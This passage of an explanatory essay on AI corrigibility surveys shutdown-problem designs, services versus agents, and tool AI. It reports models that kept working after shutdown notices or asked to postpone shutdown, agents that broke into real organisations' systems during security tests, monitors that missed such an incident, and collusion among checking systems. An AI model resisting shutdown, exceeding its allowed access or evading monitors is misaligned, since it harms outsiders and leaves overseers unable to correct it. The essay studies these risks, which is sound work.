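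Corrigibility also differs from low impact. A corrigible AI might drain half the lake with the council's permission and remain easy to stop throughout. By contrast, several of the agents with impact penalties in Turner and colleagues' games disabled their off switches. Corrigibility is not passivity either, since an AI that does nothing when its off switch breaks fails the third condition.

### Paying the AI not to care

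Soares and colleagues studied a shutdown button as a simple case of the wider problem of getting an AI to accept correction. They wanted a utility function that makes the AI shut down when someone presses the button, without giving it a reason to prevent or cause the press. They also wanted the AI to pursue its normal goal unless the button is pressed, and to build only successors that obey the button too.

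A fixed reward for shutting down doesn't work. If the reward is too small, the AI will try to stay on. If it is too large, the AI will try to get itself switched off, perhaps by doing something alarming. Even a well-chosen reward would soon become too small or too large, because the reward the AI expects from staying on changes as it works.

Utility indifference, a technique of Armstrong's, adjusts the reward to match. Let U_N be the score for the normal task, U_S the score for shutting down properly, and a the action the AI takes before it learns whether anyone will press the button. The AI's score is

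U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a) if somebody does

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a].

Suppose the lake AI expects 60 points for its catch if it keeps running and 5 for an orderly shutdown. The compensation f is then 55, so it expects 60 either way. If it finds a better net and expects 80 from running, f rises to 75. Because f keeps the two totals equal, the AI will never give up any fish to change the chance that the button is pressed.

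Soares and colleagues found two faults with this. They proved that such an AI won't sacrifice anything, however small, to keep its successors or its machinery stoppable. Suppose the AI is writing software for new pumps, and adding a stop command would lower its catch by 0.1 points. Without the command, the pumps would run on after a shutdown, and U_S would fall from 5 to −1,000. But f compensates for the whole drop, so the AI leaves the command out.

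The other fault is that the AI plans as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose a good year is worth 100 points, a bad year is worth 20, and the two are equally likely, so the average is 60. The AI could build a device that presses its own button in bad years. The button would then stay unpressed only in good years, so the expected score without a press would be 100, and the AI would get the same amount as compensation after a press. The AI would therefore arrange to be shut down whenever things went badly. If it couldn't reach the button, it might commit to doing something destructive in bad years so that people would press it.

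*Human Control* (2023) describes a later fix called causal indifference. The AI still has no reason to influence which instruction it receives, but it has a reason to prepare for every possible instruction and to avoid building subagents that nobody can correct. That would solve the problem with the pumps. Designers would still have to define shutting down, which Soares and colleagues thought difficult for any AI in charge of machinery. If the lake AI supplies the fish with oxygen, shutting down immediately will kill them, but an AI that is allowed to make everything safe first could use that permission to justify staying on.

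### An AI that is unsure what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers an AI that wants what is good for a person but is uncertain what that is. The AI can carry out its plan at once, tell the person about the plan and wait for a decision, or switch itself off. The paper sets the value of the AI being off at 0.

Suppose the lake AI wants to introduce a new species of fish. It thinks that the plan is worth +10 to the town with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth

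0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4.

If the AI waits, a warden who knows the plan's true value will allow it when it is good and switch the AI off when it is bad. Waiting is therefore worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

The AI gains 4 points by leaving its off switch alone, even with no special reward for shutting down, because the warden's decision gives it information about whether it should act. If the switch operated at random, waiting would never score higher than the better of acting and switching off.

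The incentive vanishes if the AI is certain. An AI that is sure the plan is worth +10 expects 10 whether it acts or waits, and the slightest doubt about the warden makes acting better. Human error weakens the incentive too. If the warden makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad, waiting is worth

8(1 − e) − 4e = 8 − 12e,

so the AI acts without asking once e is above one third.

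The more certain the AI is that its plan is good, the less error it will accept from a warden. After a year of study it may be 99 per cent sure. Acting is then worth 9.7 and waiting 9.9 − 10.1e, so it will bypass any warden who errs more than about 2 per cent of the time. An AI that learns faster than its overseers will therefore tend to become harder to correct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which would be irresponsible to let the child switch it off, and a very capable AI might view the town council's judgement in much the same way.

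For an AI whose beliefs about the plan's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they derived the incentive to wait:

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here π is the probability that the person lets the plan go ahead, given its true value, and π′ is how steeply that probability rises as that value increases. Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrules the AI's best guess. The AI does better by waiting if it is uncertain enough and the person's choices track the plan's value closely enough. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that the AI's choice depends on only five statistics.

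Designers could try to keep the AI uncertain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes it less useful, especially when it has many options. In their model, the warden is the AI's only source of information. If it had other sources, the AI might disable the switch, study the lake for itself and then decide.

Soares and colleagues had a more basic objection to relying on uncertainty. The designers may make a mistake in the rule by which the AI learns what people want. Their deliberately simple example is an AI that must maximise everyone's inner satisfaction and is unsure how. It would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, but still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. It would treat their protests as information about their satisfaction, not as evidence that its rule was wrong.

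### Not caring how long it runs

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes agents with incomplete preferences, which Thornley had earlier defended against the claim that they leave an agent open to exploitation. These agents would have preferences between trajectories (possible lives of the agent, from start to shutdown) of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. This lack of preference would persist however much better either trajectory became, whereas exact indifference would give way to a preference if either trajectory improved slightly.

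Thornley argues that an AI with no preference about how long it runs wouldn't resist shutdown at random, even though an agent with no preference between two options chooses between them at random. The argument is that a competent agent never chooses the length of its life outright. Whatever it does, it might be shut down tomorrow or run for years, so it can only shift the probabilities. An agent with no preference between two results won't give anything up to make one more likely. Similarly, someone who likes every ice-cream flavour equally, and is about to get one by spinning a wheel, has no reason to bribe the seller to rig it.

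In this version of Thornley's main example, which uses tonnes of fish in place of paperclips, an AI that resists shutdown gets one tonne less in the first season but is much more likely to have a second season.

| Choice | Catch if shut down after one season | Catch if shut down after two | Expected catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

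An ordinary maximiser resists because resisting gives a higher expected catch (1.8 against 1.2). Thornley's agent compares the choices separately for each length of time it might run. It allows shutdown because that gives a larger catch whether it runs for one season (1 against 0) or two (3 against 2). This result doesn't depend on the AI having good aims, so Thornley offers it as a third line of defence in case training fails to give an AI the right values or an aversion to resisting. The proof would not apply if the AI could resist without losing any fish, or if resisting increased its catch at every length.

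Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the design sacrifices too much performance. People often want an AI to run longer so that it can do more good, but this agent doesn't take that into account. A lake AI of this kind would presumably not spend anything on a backup generator to keep running through a power cut. Thornley argues that such agents can still be useful, since they pursue their goals as if they had no influence over when they will be shut down. That may be enough for a task like setting quotas, where someone else can manage the AI's power supply.

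Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained agents to behave this way. Each agent played the same small grid game 32 times in a row, collecting coins, and could press a button that delayed its shutdown. It could not remember its earlier choices. The reward for a coin of value c was

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · c/m,

where λ was 0.9, i is the number of the current run, a is how often the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could collect at this length. With two lengths, an agent that has chosen the long game four times out of four gets 0.81 of the normal reward for choosing it again, but 1.23 times the normal reward for the short game. Since it can't remember which it chose, its best policy is to pick a length at random and then collect as much as it can.

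In unfamiliar grids, these agents collected 11 or 18 per cent more of the coins available at their chosen game length than conventionally trained agents did, depending on the learning algorithm. That measure excludes the coins an agent misses by choosing a short game, which is the loss Thorstad worries about.

A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports results for two small language models trained on multiple-choice questions about short and long tasks. The models were then tested on a new kind of question, in which they could give something up to raise the chance of being shut down later rather than sooner. The average probability of choosing to do so fell from 0.62 to 0.30 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.42 to 0.23 for Llama-3.1-8B. Before training, this was the most likely answer to more than half the questions, and afterwards to almost none.

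This is encouraging because the training included no such trade-offs. But a probability of 0.30 is still far from zero, and choosing an answer to a written question is much easier than giving up a real advantage in the middle of a task. Llama also overgeneralised and became reluctant to influence its shutdown even when doing so improved its score at every length. One of the researchers conceded that the preferences alone don't stop an agent from building subagents. Exact copies would share the agent's neutrality, and it would not give anything up to hide them, so people would have a good chance of noticing them.

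### Putting control first

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the AI five objectives in order of priority. The AI must wait for a human decision, keep the off switch usable, tell the truth, avoid irreversible changes (which Nayebi measures with a version of attainable utility preservation), and lastly do its task. Each objective has its own score, and the weights are far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for disobedience.

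For a task that scores between −10 and 10, weights of 43, 30, 22, 21 and 1 on the AI's five scores can meet Nayebi's conditions. Acting without permission lowers the first score from +1 to −1, which loses 86 points at a weight of 43. Truthfulness, low impact and the task can add at most 44, 21 and 20 points, or 85 in total, so the AI waits for permission.

Nayebi proved that in a single round of the off-switch game, this AI always waits, however sure it is of its plan and however unreliable the person is. This removes a weakness of the original game, where a confident AI had reason to bypass a person who makes mistakes. Another theorem covers many rounds, new agents the AI creates, and objectives it has learned imperfectly. The chance of a violation then stays below a limit that depends on the size of the errors.

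Nayebi also proved that being corrigible and being beneficial are independent properties. An AI that always waits for approval will do harm if the person approves harmful plans. To show that the AI does good on balance, Nayebi has to assume that people switch it off whenever they would expect its plan to be worse than doing nothing.

The truthfulness objective looks like the weak point. It requires only that each of the AI's statements be true, so a lake AI could fully satisfy it by reporting a record catch and leaving out the dying frogs. Soares and colleagues warned in 2015 that if an AI has reasons to mislead people, a penalty for deception gives it an incentive to look for methods that the definition doesn't cover. They compared such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element, and wanted designs in which the AI has no reason to mislead anyone. Nayebi's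 ranking reduces the conflict, but the AI would still get more of its task done if people approved more plans.

Nayebi proved that no general procedure can determine whether an AI that an attacker has modified will ever break the rules, but checking its behaviour over a fixed number of steps is feasible.

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, proposed in 2024 to drop the task and make corrigibility the AI's only goal. Any second goal could give the AI a reason to give up some corrigibility to achieve it. Harms's AI would regard itself as a possibly flawed tool and try to keep the person in charge able to find and fix its flaws. It would do useful work because that person asked for it. Harms also hoped that a roughly corrigible AI would help people make it more corrigible, so training would not have to be perfect.

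Harms later reported serious flaws in the proposal. The mathematical measure of corrigibility had an error that would make an AI dangerous even if it had learned to pursue the measure exactly. The idea that a nearly corrigible AI would be drawn towards full corrigibility was also misleading because it relied on conditions the original essays had missed. Harms still considered corrigibility a better target than the alternatives, but the proposal now lacks a precise definition of its only goal.

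### What models do when someone tells them to stop

In the best-known experiment, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that it would be shut down when it requested the next problem. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 2 per cent of runs after being told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

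Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected in 2025 that the models resisting shutdown were confused. When they explained exactly how to comply, the three leading models they tested stopped resisting. The models complied even when told that they would be wiped and replaced with a more capable model. This is hard to reconcile with a drive to survive, since an agent that cared about its own existence should have resisted more.

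Thorstad accepts that some future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations, but thinks these results provide little evidence about whether they would do so when a catastrophe was at stake. Nothing serious depended on the maths problems, and most of the resistance that persisted came from one model. These points are fair, but the classic argument requires only an unfinished task, not a drive to survive, and carrying on with maths problems is consistent with that. The experiments with clearer instructions show that most of these models will follow a plain order even if it leaves the task unfinished.

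Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tried to separate unwillingness from doubt about who was giving the order. They inserted requests to stop into recordings of software work and asked seven recent models how they would continue. In the main experiment, of 63,000 trials, the model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator. In a smaller one it could not. The researchers also planted 32 false requests per model in files that it read while working, where the right response was to carry on. These are the results for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks:

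| Model | Did not stop, signature check available | Did not stop, no check | Stopped for a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

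Much of what looks like resistance in the second column may therefore be reasonable suspicion. Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine requests it couldn't check, but it also ignored all but one of the false ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for almost anyone. A town would also have a problem if any angler could switch off its AI by adding a note to the catch records.

Doubt about whether a request is genuine doesn't explain every failure to stop. In recordings of real developers' sessions, 61 per cent of the failures came after the model had verified the request. In about a quarter of the failures in those sessions, the model said that the task came first. Kimi K3 confirmed one request and then asked to postpone the shutdown because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". When another message warned that its budget was nearly used up and that it must stop, it treated the warning as a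 reason to hurry. Other failures came from confusion. In nearly a fifth of the failures in the developers' sessions, the model appeared to agree to stop but selected the option to postpone.

These findings suggest a habit of finishing the job and uncertainty about whose orders count, more than a wish to keep existing. But the stated reasons may not be the real ones, and Biyani and colleagues tested only how models respond once a request arrives. An AI that persuaded its operators never to send a request would get a perfect score while violating the second condition of corrigibility.

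### What developers ask for

The main developers now put rules about human control in writing. In a constitution published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its Claude models to give very high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight during the current period of AI development, generally above their other ethical commitments. Its stated reason is that training may have left a model with mistaken values that no one, including the model, has noticed. Claude may object to an order and refuse to take part, but it may not use deception, sabotage or escape to resist correction or shutdown. This is close to Soares and colleagues' idea of an agent that understands it may be flawed, though Anthropic has to instil this disposition by training and cannot prove that it has succeeded.

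OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2026 treats faithfulness to human intent as the foundation for harm minimisation, honesty, human agency and care. Under the Spec, instructions are ordinarily the clearest sign of what people want, but the model should serve what they value, within firm boundaries set by OpenAI and subject to human oversight. The off-switch game similarly treats an order as evidence about a person's wishes. In the game, this lets a confident AI overrule a person it considers mistaken, so the Spec's approach depends heavily on the boundaries and oversight remaining in force.

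Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, is the strictest of the three. THE Journal reported that it ranks human control above capability, autonomy and completing the task, much as Nayebi's objectives do. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but planned for a revised version to guide its models from 2027. If its models learned the rule, they would stop even with a fix finished but not submitted, the point at which Kimi K3 asked for more time.

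## Many bounded services instead of one agent

The designs so far all restrain a single agent. Eric Drexler proposes getting the same work done without building such an agent. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes comprehensive AI services (CAIS), a model in which many systems each do a limited job and together can do anything people want from AI.

In a summary also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Rohin Shah (2019) defines a service as an AI system with a particular task and limits on what it delivers, what resources it uses and how long it takes. Drexler's standard example is machine translation. However intelligent the system becomes, its job is only to translate the sentence it receives. At the lake, one service might count fish from sonar recordings, another forecast next year's stock, and a third design a better pump.

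### From research tasks to general capability

Drexler expects AI to keep improving the way it does now, through research and development. Many writers have instead imagined superintelligence as the product of a machine that gets better at rewriting itself with each rewrite. In AI development today, researchers pick a problem, decide what kinds of solution to search through, write down an objective and run an optimisation method to find a system that meets it. Other people build benchmarks, design chips and test products. These tasks are only loosely connected, and nobody has to be good at all of them.

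Drexler assumes that advances in AI will gradually let people automate every human task, including the parts of AI research that people still do. Better tools then speed up the research that produces the next tools. No system in this loop has to modify itself, because one can design a training method, another can use it and another can test the result. When Drexler wrote the report, researchers were already using automated searches to find better network designs and training algorithms, though people still had to define what to search through.

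Drexler defines general intelligence as the ability to develop new capabilities, and he equates the "comprehensive" in Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) with the "general" in AGI. Suppose the town needs to identify a new fish parasite from photographs and no existing service can do it. The town describes what it needs to a service that develops other services. That service trains a new system or combines existing ones, tests the result and delivers it. The collection of services can therefore take on any task, although no single system in it can.

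Separating development from use means that users can receive a fixed version of the software that testers have already examined. This version doesn't need to learn while in use, because developers can pool the experience of every copy, as they do with fleets of self-driving cars. If 500 towns used the same lake software, and a certain toxic bloom struck each lake about once in fifty years, the developers would see around ten blooms a year. A system that learned only from its own lake might not encounter one for decades.

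Drexler also argues that people can guide and monitor basic AI research without slowing it down, because its products are algorithms and components that don't affect the world until someone builds an application from them. Applications need much closer guidance, but developers have to find out what customers want anyway.

The argument about automation shows that if AI can do every human task, it can do AI research. But one general model might do all those tasks. Drexler's argument that separate systems will do them therefore also relies on the claim that packing every ability into one agent would be harder and bring no benefit.

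### A system with no single goal

Drexler argues that a system of services need not behave like one big maximiser, even if every service in it is perfectly rational. The axioms of expected utility theory allow almost any goal, so a translation system can satisfy them without planning beyond the next sentence.

A group of rational agents also may not act like a single rational agent. Suppose two companies on the lake each have an AI that chooses between light and heavy fishing. If both fish lightly, each lands 30 tonnes a year. If both fish heavily, each lands 10. If only one fishes heavily, it lands 40 tonnes and the other lands none. Each AI does better by fishing heavily, whatever the other does, so both companies end up with 10 tonnes. A single agent that valued both catches would have chosen light fishing for both companies, since each would then land 30 tonnes. A goal invented afterwards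 to fit the result wouldn't help predict what the pair will do next.

Designers can use such conflicts by having one service propose plans and rewarding another for finding faults in them. The town can then ask the critic about the proposer, which it couldn't do if both were parts of one agent. But the two fishing AIs ruined the catch without sharing any purpose, so a system can be unsafe even if it is not an agent.

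Drexler also thinks instrumental convergence applies only weakly to individual services. A forecasting service with an hour to finish gains nothing from buying computers that will arrive next week. Bostrom holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, including goals that expire within the hour.

An economy full of services would still tend towards the goals on Bostrom's list, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. Towns renew contracts for software that keeps running and drop software that crashes, so the software that remains in use is the kind that stays on. Companies with useful services earn money and buy more computers. Drexler calls these tendencies tropisms, a word biologists use for growth like a plant's towards light, and argues that they don't amount to a will, just as the tendencies of an ecosystem don't.

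### Broad knowledge for narrow tasks

Drexler uses translation to show that an AI with a narrow task can need broad knowledge. Translating a chemistry textbook well takes some chemistry, and translating a novel takes some understanding of jokes, history and people's motives. Google trained one model to translate between 12 pairs of languages, and researchers found that it represented sentences with the same meaning in similar ways across languages. It had apparently learned something about meaning, but it used that knowledge only to translate. Nobody had to define translation formally, because the training examples and the scoring made the task clear.

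Drexler expects stronger optimisation to make a system more focused on its task. If developers reward speed and efficiency as well as quality, any computation spent on anything other than the task lowers the score. Well-optimised components would therefore have no spare computation for unrelated plans such as world domination.

This is convincing for translation, where each job is short and the only output is text. Drexler leaves open how many other tasks are like it. A service that runs the lake's pumps all summer has to prepare for storms and breakdowns, so planning ahead is part of its job and optimisation won't remove it. Shah accepts Drexler's point that a trained system can work without learning anything more, but notes that safety researchers mostly worry about systems that do learn or plan while they work. Drexler agrees that broad knowledge would be extremely dangerous in an autonomous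 corporation that maximised profit without constraint.

### Keeping services from colluding

Using some AI systems to check others fails if they all collude. In the worst case that safety researchers discuss, each superintelligent system works out that others like it exist and joins them in deceiving people. Drexler considers such collusion fragile and lists the conditions that help or hinder it.

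| Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
|---|---|
| There are few systems | There are many |
| It works even when some systems refuse | A single refusal ruins it |
| The systems have similar histories and goals | They have different histories and opposing goals |
| They interact repeatedly and see what the others do | Each decides once and sees little of what the others do |
| They all know that these conditions hold | They lack this shared knowledge |

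Designers have ordinary reasons to prefer the conditions on the right, since several competing proposals are usually better than one and independent critics catch more mistakes. Drexler adds that even a system clever enough to infer that others like it exist would also infer that some of them are adversarial judges, and would see that deception was risky.

Differences between the systems matter more than their number. Suppose five critics review a fishing plan with a serious flaw, and each has a 20 per cent chance of missing it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. But if the critics are five copies of one model with the same information, they may all make the same mistake, and the chance could be as high as 1 in 5. Drexler gives good reasons to doubt that collusion is inevitable, but the protection from using several critics depends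 on developers paying for systems that really differ.

### Separate roles instead of separate systems

Drexler had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single large language model turned out to be able to translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. In 2023, he proposed the open agency model, which divides work by role rather than by ability. Generative models write a variety of plans, most of which go unused. Other models criticise and compare the plans, and task agents with budgets and schedules carry out the chosen one in small steps. Further models monitor the results so that people can revise the plan. Large general models could fill any or all of these roles.

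Drexler accepts that a single agent may be best for quick, narrow tasks such as driving a car or playing a board game. He proposes the open agency for projects like building a factory or developing a drug, which people already divide among planners, managers, workers and auditors.

*The Resource Frame*, an essay that Drexler revised in January 2026, calls this pattern a structured agency architecture. It has four roles, which at the lake might look like this:

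| Role | Who or what fills it | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Several models write plans for next season | They produce documents and cannot act on them |
| Choice | The council picks a plan or asks for changes, after other models have pointed out the risks | It approves one season at a time |
| Execution | Separate systems issue quotas and run the pumps | Each has one task, a budget and an end date |
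| Assessment | Other models measure the fish and the water and compare them with the plan's forecasts | They report to the council and cannot change the plan |

If one of the planning models produces a plan to poison the lake and net the dead fish, the council receives it as one of several proposals. A critic can point out that people drink the water. If the council approves the plan anyway, the system that runs the pumps still has no budget for poison. Slower harm could more easily get past all four roles. A plan to add a little fertiliser every spring might look good to everyone, and the assessors would detect the resulting algae only if somebody had asked them to measure it.

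Drexler also expects an open agency to be easier to correct. The planning models get their goals from a prompt, so the council can change the goals by writing a new prompt. The plans have to be written down for other systems to carry out, so people can read them and reject any that are poorly explained. But the systems that carry out the plans are still agents, and the council would have to be able to stop them in the middle of a task.

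### What training selects for

Drexler thinks people expect AI to resist such treatment because every intelligent creature they know is a product of evolution. Evolution kept the organisms that survived and reproduced, so animals developed abilities that served survival. *The Resource Frame* contrasts this with machine learning, where training keeps the network settings that reduce errors on a task and developers keep the designs that people find useful. Neither process rewards a system for continuing to exist. Drexler compares AI to domestic animals. Farmers bred cattle for docility and milk, which left them less able to survive in the wild.

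Language models can still pick up survival-like motives from their training text, which describes people who want to stay alive, gain power and carry out long plans. The models can then imitate this behaviour when the context prompts it. *The Resource Frame* argues that such learned patterns are shallower than an animal's drives, because they depend on context and developers can train them away. This is plausible, but the essay offers no experiments to support it, and a model that is only imitating a power-hungry character can still do real damage.

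Selection for usefulness may also produce some of the self-preserving behaviour that Drexler attributes to evolution. Customers want persistent agents, and Kimi K3 asked for its shutdown to wait until it had submitted its fix, a request that doesn't require a survival instinct.

Drexler argues that the burden of proof lies with the pessimists. They have to show that every sufficiently capable AI will become a dangerous agent, while he has to show only that some capable designs remain steerable. This is right about what engineers could build, but an example of a safe design doesn't show what companies will build.

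### The risks Drexler accepts

Drexler does not claim that services are safe in themselves. Services that can build any kind of AI can build a dangerous agent, and there is "no bright line" between services and agents. Drexler expects someone to create AGI unless others actively prevent it, because so many people want to. Someone might, for instance, build an adaptive agent whose only goal is to make money. Criminals and other bad actors could use services to do harm. Legitimate services could destroy jobs and privacy, and groups of services might interact in ways that resemble an agent nobody designed.

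Drexler is also concerned about services that harm people by pleasing them. *The Resource Frame* treats this as the main danger of selecting AI for usefulness, and gives the example of social media algorithms that held people's attention, as their designers had selected them to do, but caused addiction and polarisation.

Drexler hopes that highly capable services will come first, so that people can use them to build strong defences against rogue agents before anyone builds a superintelligent one. Wei Dai, commenting on Shah's summary of Drexler's report, asked why there would be a gap, since somebody could combine the services into an agent, or use them to design one, as soon as they existed. Shah suggested that Drexler would expect this agent to be little more capable than the services around it, and so unable to take over. Dai replied that Drexler would then have had no reason to discuss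 special defences against agents at such length. Shah eventually agreed that the timing was crucial and that Drexler's arguments were not strong enough to settle it.

### Would services stay separate?

Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2019) illustrates the case for separate services with a car, a crane and a gun. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one body, but engineers did better by building a different machine for each. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo doubts that thinking divides up as neatly. Ngo thinks more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

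Ngo gives writing the essay itself as an example of a task that is hard to divide. It required an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, formed from conversations and reading, which kept changing as Ngo wrote. It is hard to see how one service could hold that impression while another wrote the sentences. A single system might do the task by dividing the work internally, but people would probably not understand that division, whereas in CAIS each service has a known task. Many tasks also draw on the same abilities, so it may be more efficient to put those abilities in one system.

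Shah reached a similar conclusion from the history of deep learning. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained on a whole task had overtaken systems that engineers assembled from parts. Shah expected services to arrive first because structured systems need less computing power, but thought a unified agent would outperform them at most tasks once someone could build one.

Drexler argues that coordinating services is itself a service, so users could have the convenience of a single assistant without a single agent behind it. Drexler later conceded that language models had seriously weakened the argument that a general agent would be too complex to build, since one model can do so many things. But the same models are easy to adapt to narrow jobs, and Drexler still saw no good reason to prefer a powerful unified agent.

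Coordinating the services may bring back the agent they were meant to replace. Ngo points out that a service that assigns work to all the others needs broad knowledge of the world and may have to follow a complex plan for as long as the plan takes. If this coordinator has a goal of its own, it can use the other services to pursue that goal. At the lake, each service might run for an hour while the coordinator runs for years. Ngo guesses that Drexler would split the coordinator into bounded services too, which again raises the question of whether the divided version could compete.

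Companies may also remove people from the system. Once a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's advice, a company has little reason to keep the executive, and the services might then merge into a system with an unlimited goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

Alexander adds two doubts about how far intelligence can be separated from agency. Training an AI in a simulated world might be the easiest way to teach it general reasoning, but it might also give the AI drives, as evolution did with living things. Thinking well may also require choosing what to read, whom to ask and which part of a problem to tackle first. Alexander was unsure whether AI could keep avoiding such choices. Agents that can browse the web and run their own experiments now make them routinely. They can do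 so within a bounded task, but their developers can no longer describe them as fixed functions from a question to an answer.

### Services and long-running agents in 2026

Drexler's forecast has partly come true. Developers often build products from several models, search tools and ordinary programs, which *The Resource Frame* calls a compound AI system. Teams of agents divide up large jobs, and AI helps to design, train and evaluate other AI without any one system rewriting itself. But the components often run on the same few general models, as Ngo and Shah might have expected, and this reduces the variety that Drexler relies on to prevent collusion. Many agents also work for hours at a time. Their tasks still end, but they can do far more before then than a system that translates one sentence.

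In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic reported four incidents in which its models broke into the systems of real outside organisations during security tests. Each model had the finite task of retrieving a hidden piece of information from a practice target. Each was told it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected. In each run, a single copy of a model worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours.

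Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination with other agents and no attempt to hide evidence. This fits Drexler's view that a bounded task gives an AI no reason to seek lasting power. The models still harmed outsiders. Anthropic attributes this to recklessness, meaning a willingness to do harm to complete the task, and to biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted evidence to justify carrying on. One model kept concluding that the real internet was a simulation. Another recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. The instructions had not specified which systems were off limits.

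Drexler could fairly reply that a service is supposed to have bounded resources as well as a bounded task, and these models had access to the whole internet. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly isolated. Telling a model about a limit is much weaker than enforcing it. For example, a lake AI ordered to land forty tonnes by October might take them from the next lake after wrongly concluding that the town owns both.

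The conditions were unusual because the models had instructions to carry out cyberattacks and ran without the safeguards that protect Anthropic's released products. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and a search of about 481 million records found no other case as severe. But when Anthropic recreated parts of the incidents in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying case, took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models still behaved in similar ways about 30 per cent of the time.

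Anthropic also checked whether other AI systems would have caught the incidents. Its newest monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Another set, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led those monitors to the same wrong conclusion as the model, that the environment was simulated. Five critics that all think alike could share a mistake in the same way, without colluding.

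## Tools and predictors that advise but do not act

An AI service can still change the world directly, by issuing quotas or running pumps, whereas a tool AI would leave every action to people. Holden Karnofsky (2012) gave this idea its best-known form in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, his assessment of the institute (later MIRI) for the charity evaluator GiveWell. The institute hoped to build a superintelligent agent with carefully designed goals, but Karnofsky wanted advanced AI to work more like Google Maps. He put the chance that an agent of the kind the institute planned would bring disaster at more than 90 per cent, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the design.

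### A map instead of a driver

Google Maps scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. The user can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. The program has no score that rises when the user obeys, so it has no reason to trick anyone. Karnofsky breaks the work of both tools and agents into two steps:

1. Calculate which action would do most to raise some quantity, given a fixed set of data.
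2. If the system is an agent, carry out that action. If it is a tool, explain the action, its likely effects and the main alternatives.

A tool AI for the lake would list several quotas with the predicted catch and fish stock for each, and the warden would set one of them. Karnofsky thought that in nearly all existing software, programmers could separate working out the options from acting on one. IBM's quiz-playing program Watson, for example, could display its top answers with their scores instead of speaking one aloud. But this separation also makes a tool easy to turn into an agent, since a programmer only has to add the instruction to act.

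An oracle is an AI that answers questions. Karnofsky distinguished tools from two kinds of oracle that the institute had discussed. The first is an agent with its own goals that people confine and force to answer. The second has the goal of answering helpfully, which its designers would have to define as carefully as any other goal. Karnofsky's tool has no goal that depends on how people respond to its answers.

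Critics told Karnofsky that even a tool might need to act to gather data. An AI estimating a lake's fish stock, for example, might net half the fish to get a better count. Karnofsky answered that a tool treats its data as fixed. If more data would help, it can recommend a survey and explain why, and people can let it run certain surveys by itself once its recommendations have proved sound.

### Plans that people cannot check

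Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that most of the difficulty lies in Karnofsky's first step, which Karnofsky had made look simple. His sketched program scores every possible action, but even Google Maps can't examine every possible route, and harder problems need much cleverer search. It is easy to calculate what any sequence of moves does to a Rubik's Cube, yet researchers needed about 15 years to prove that some positions take at least 20 moves. They needed another 15 to find a program that could solve every position in 20, which required studying the puzzle's structure and inventing new algorithms. A tool that planned better than people would have to do this kind of research before it displayed anything, so Yudkowsky expected it to work internally much like an agent.

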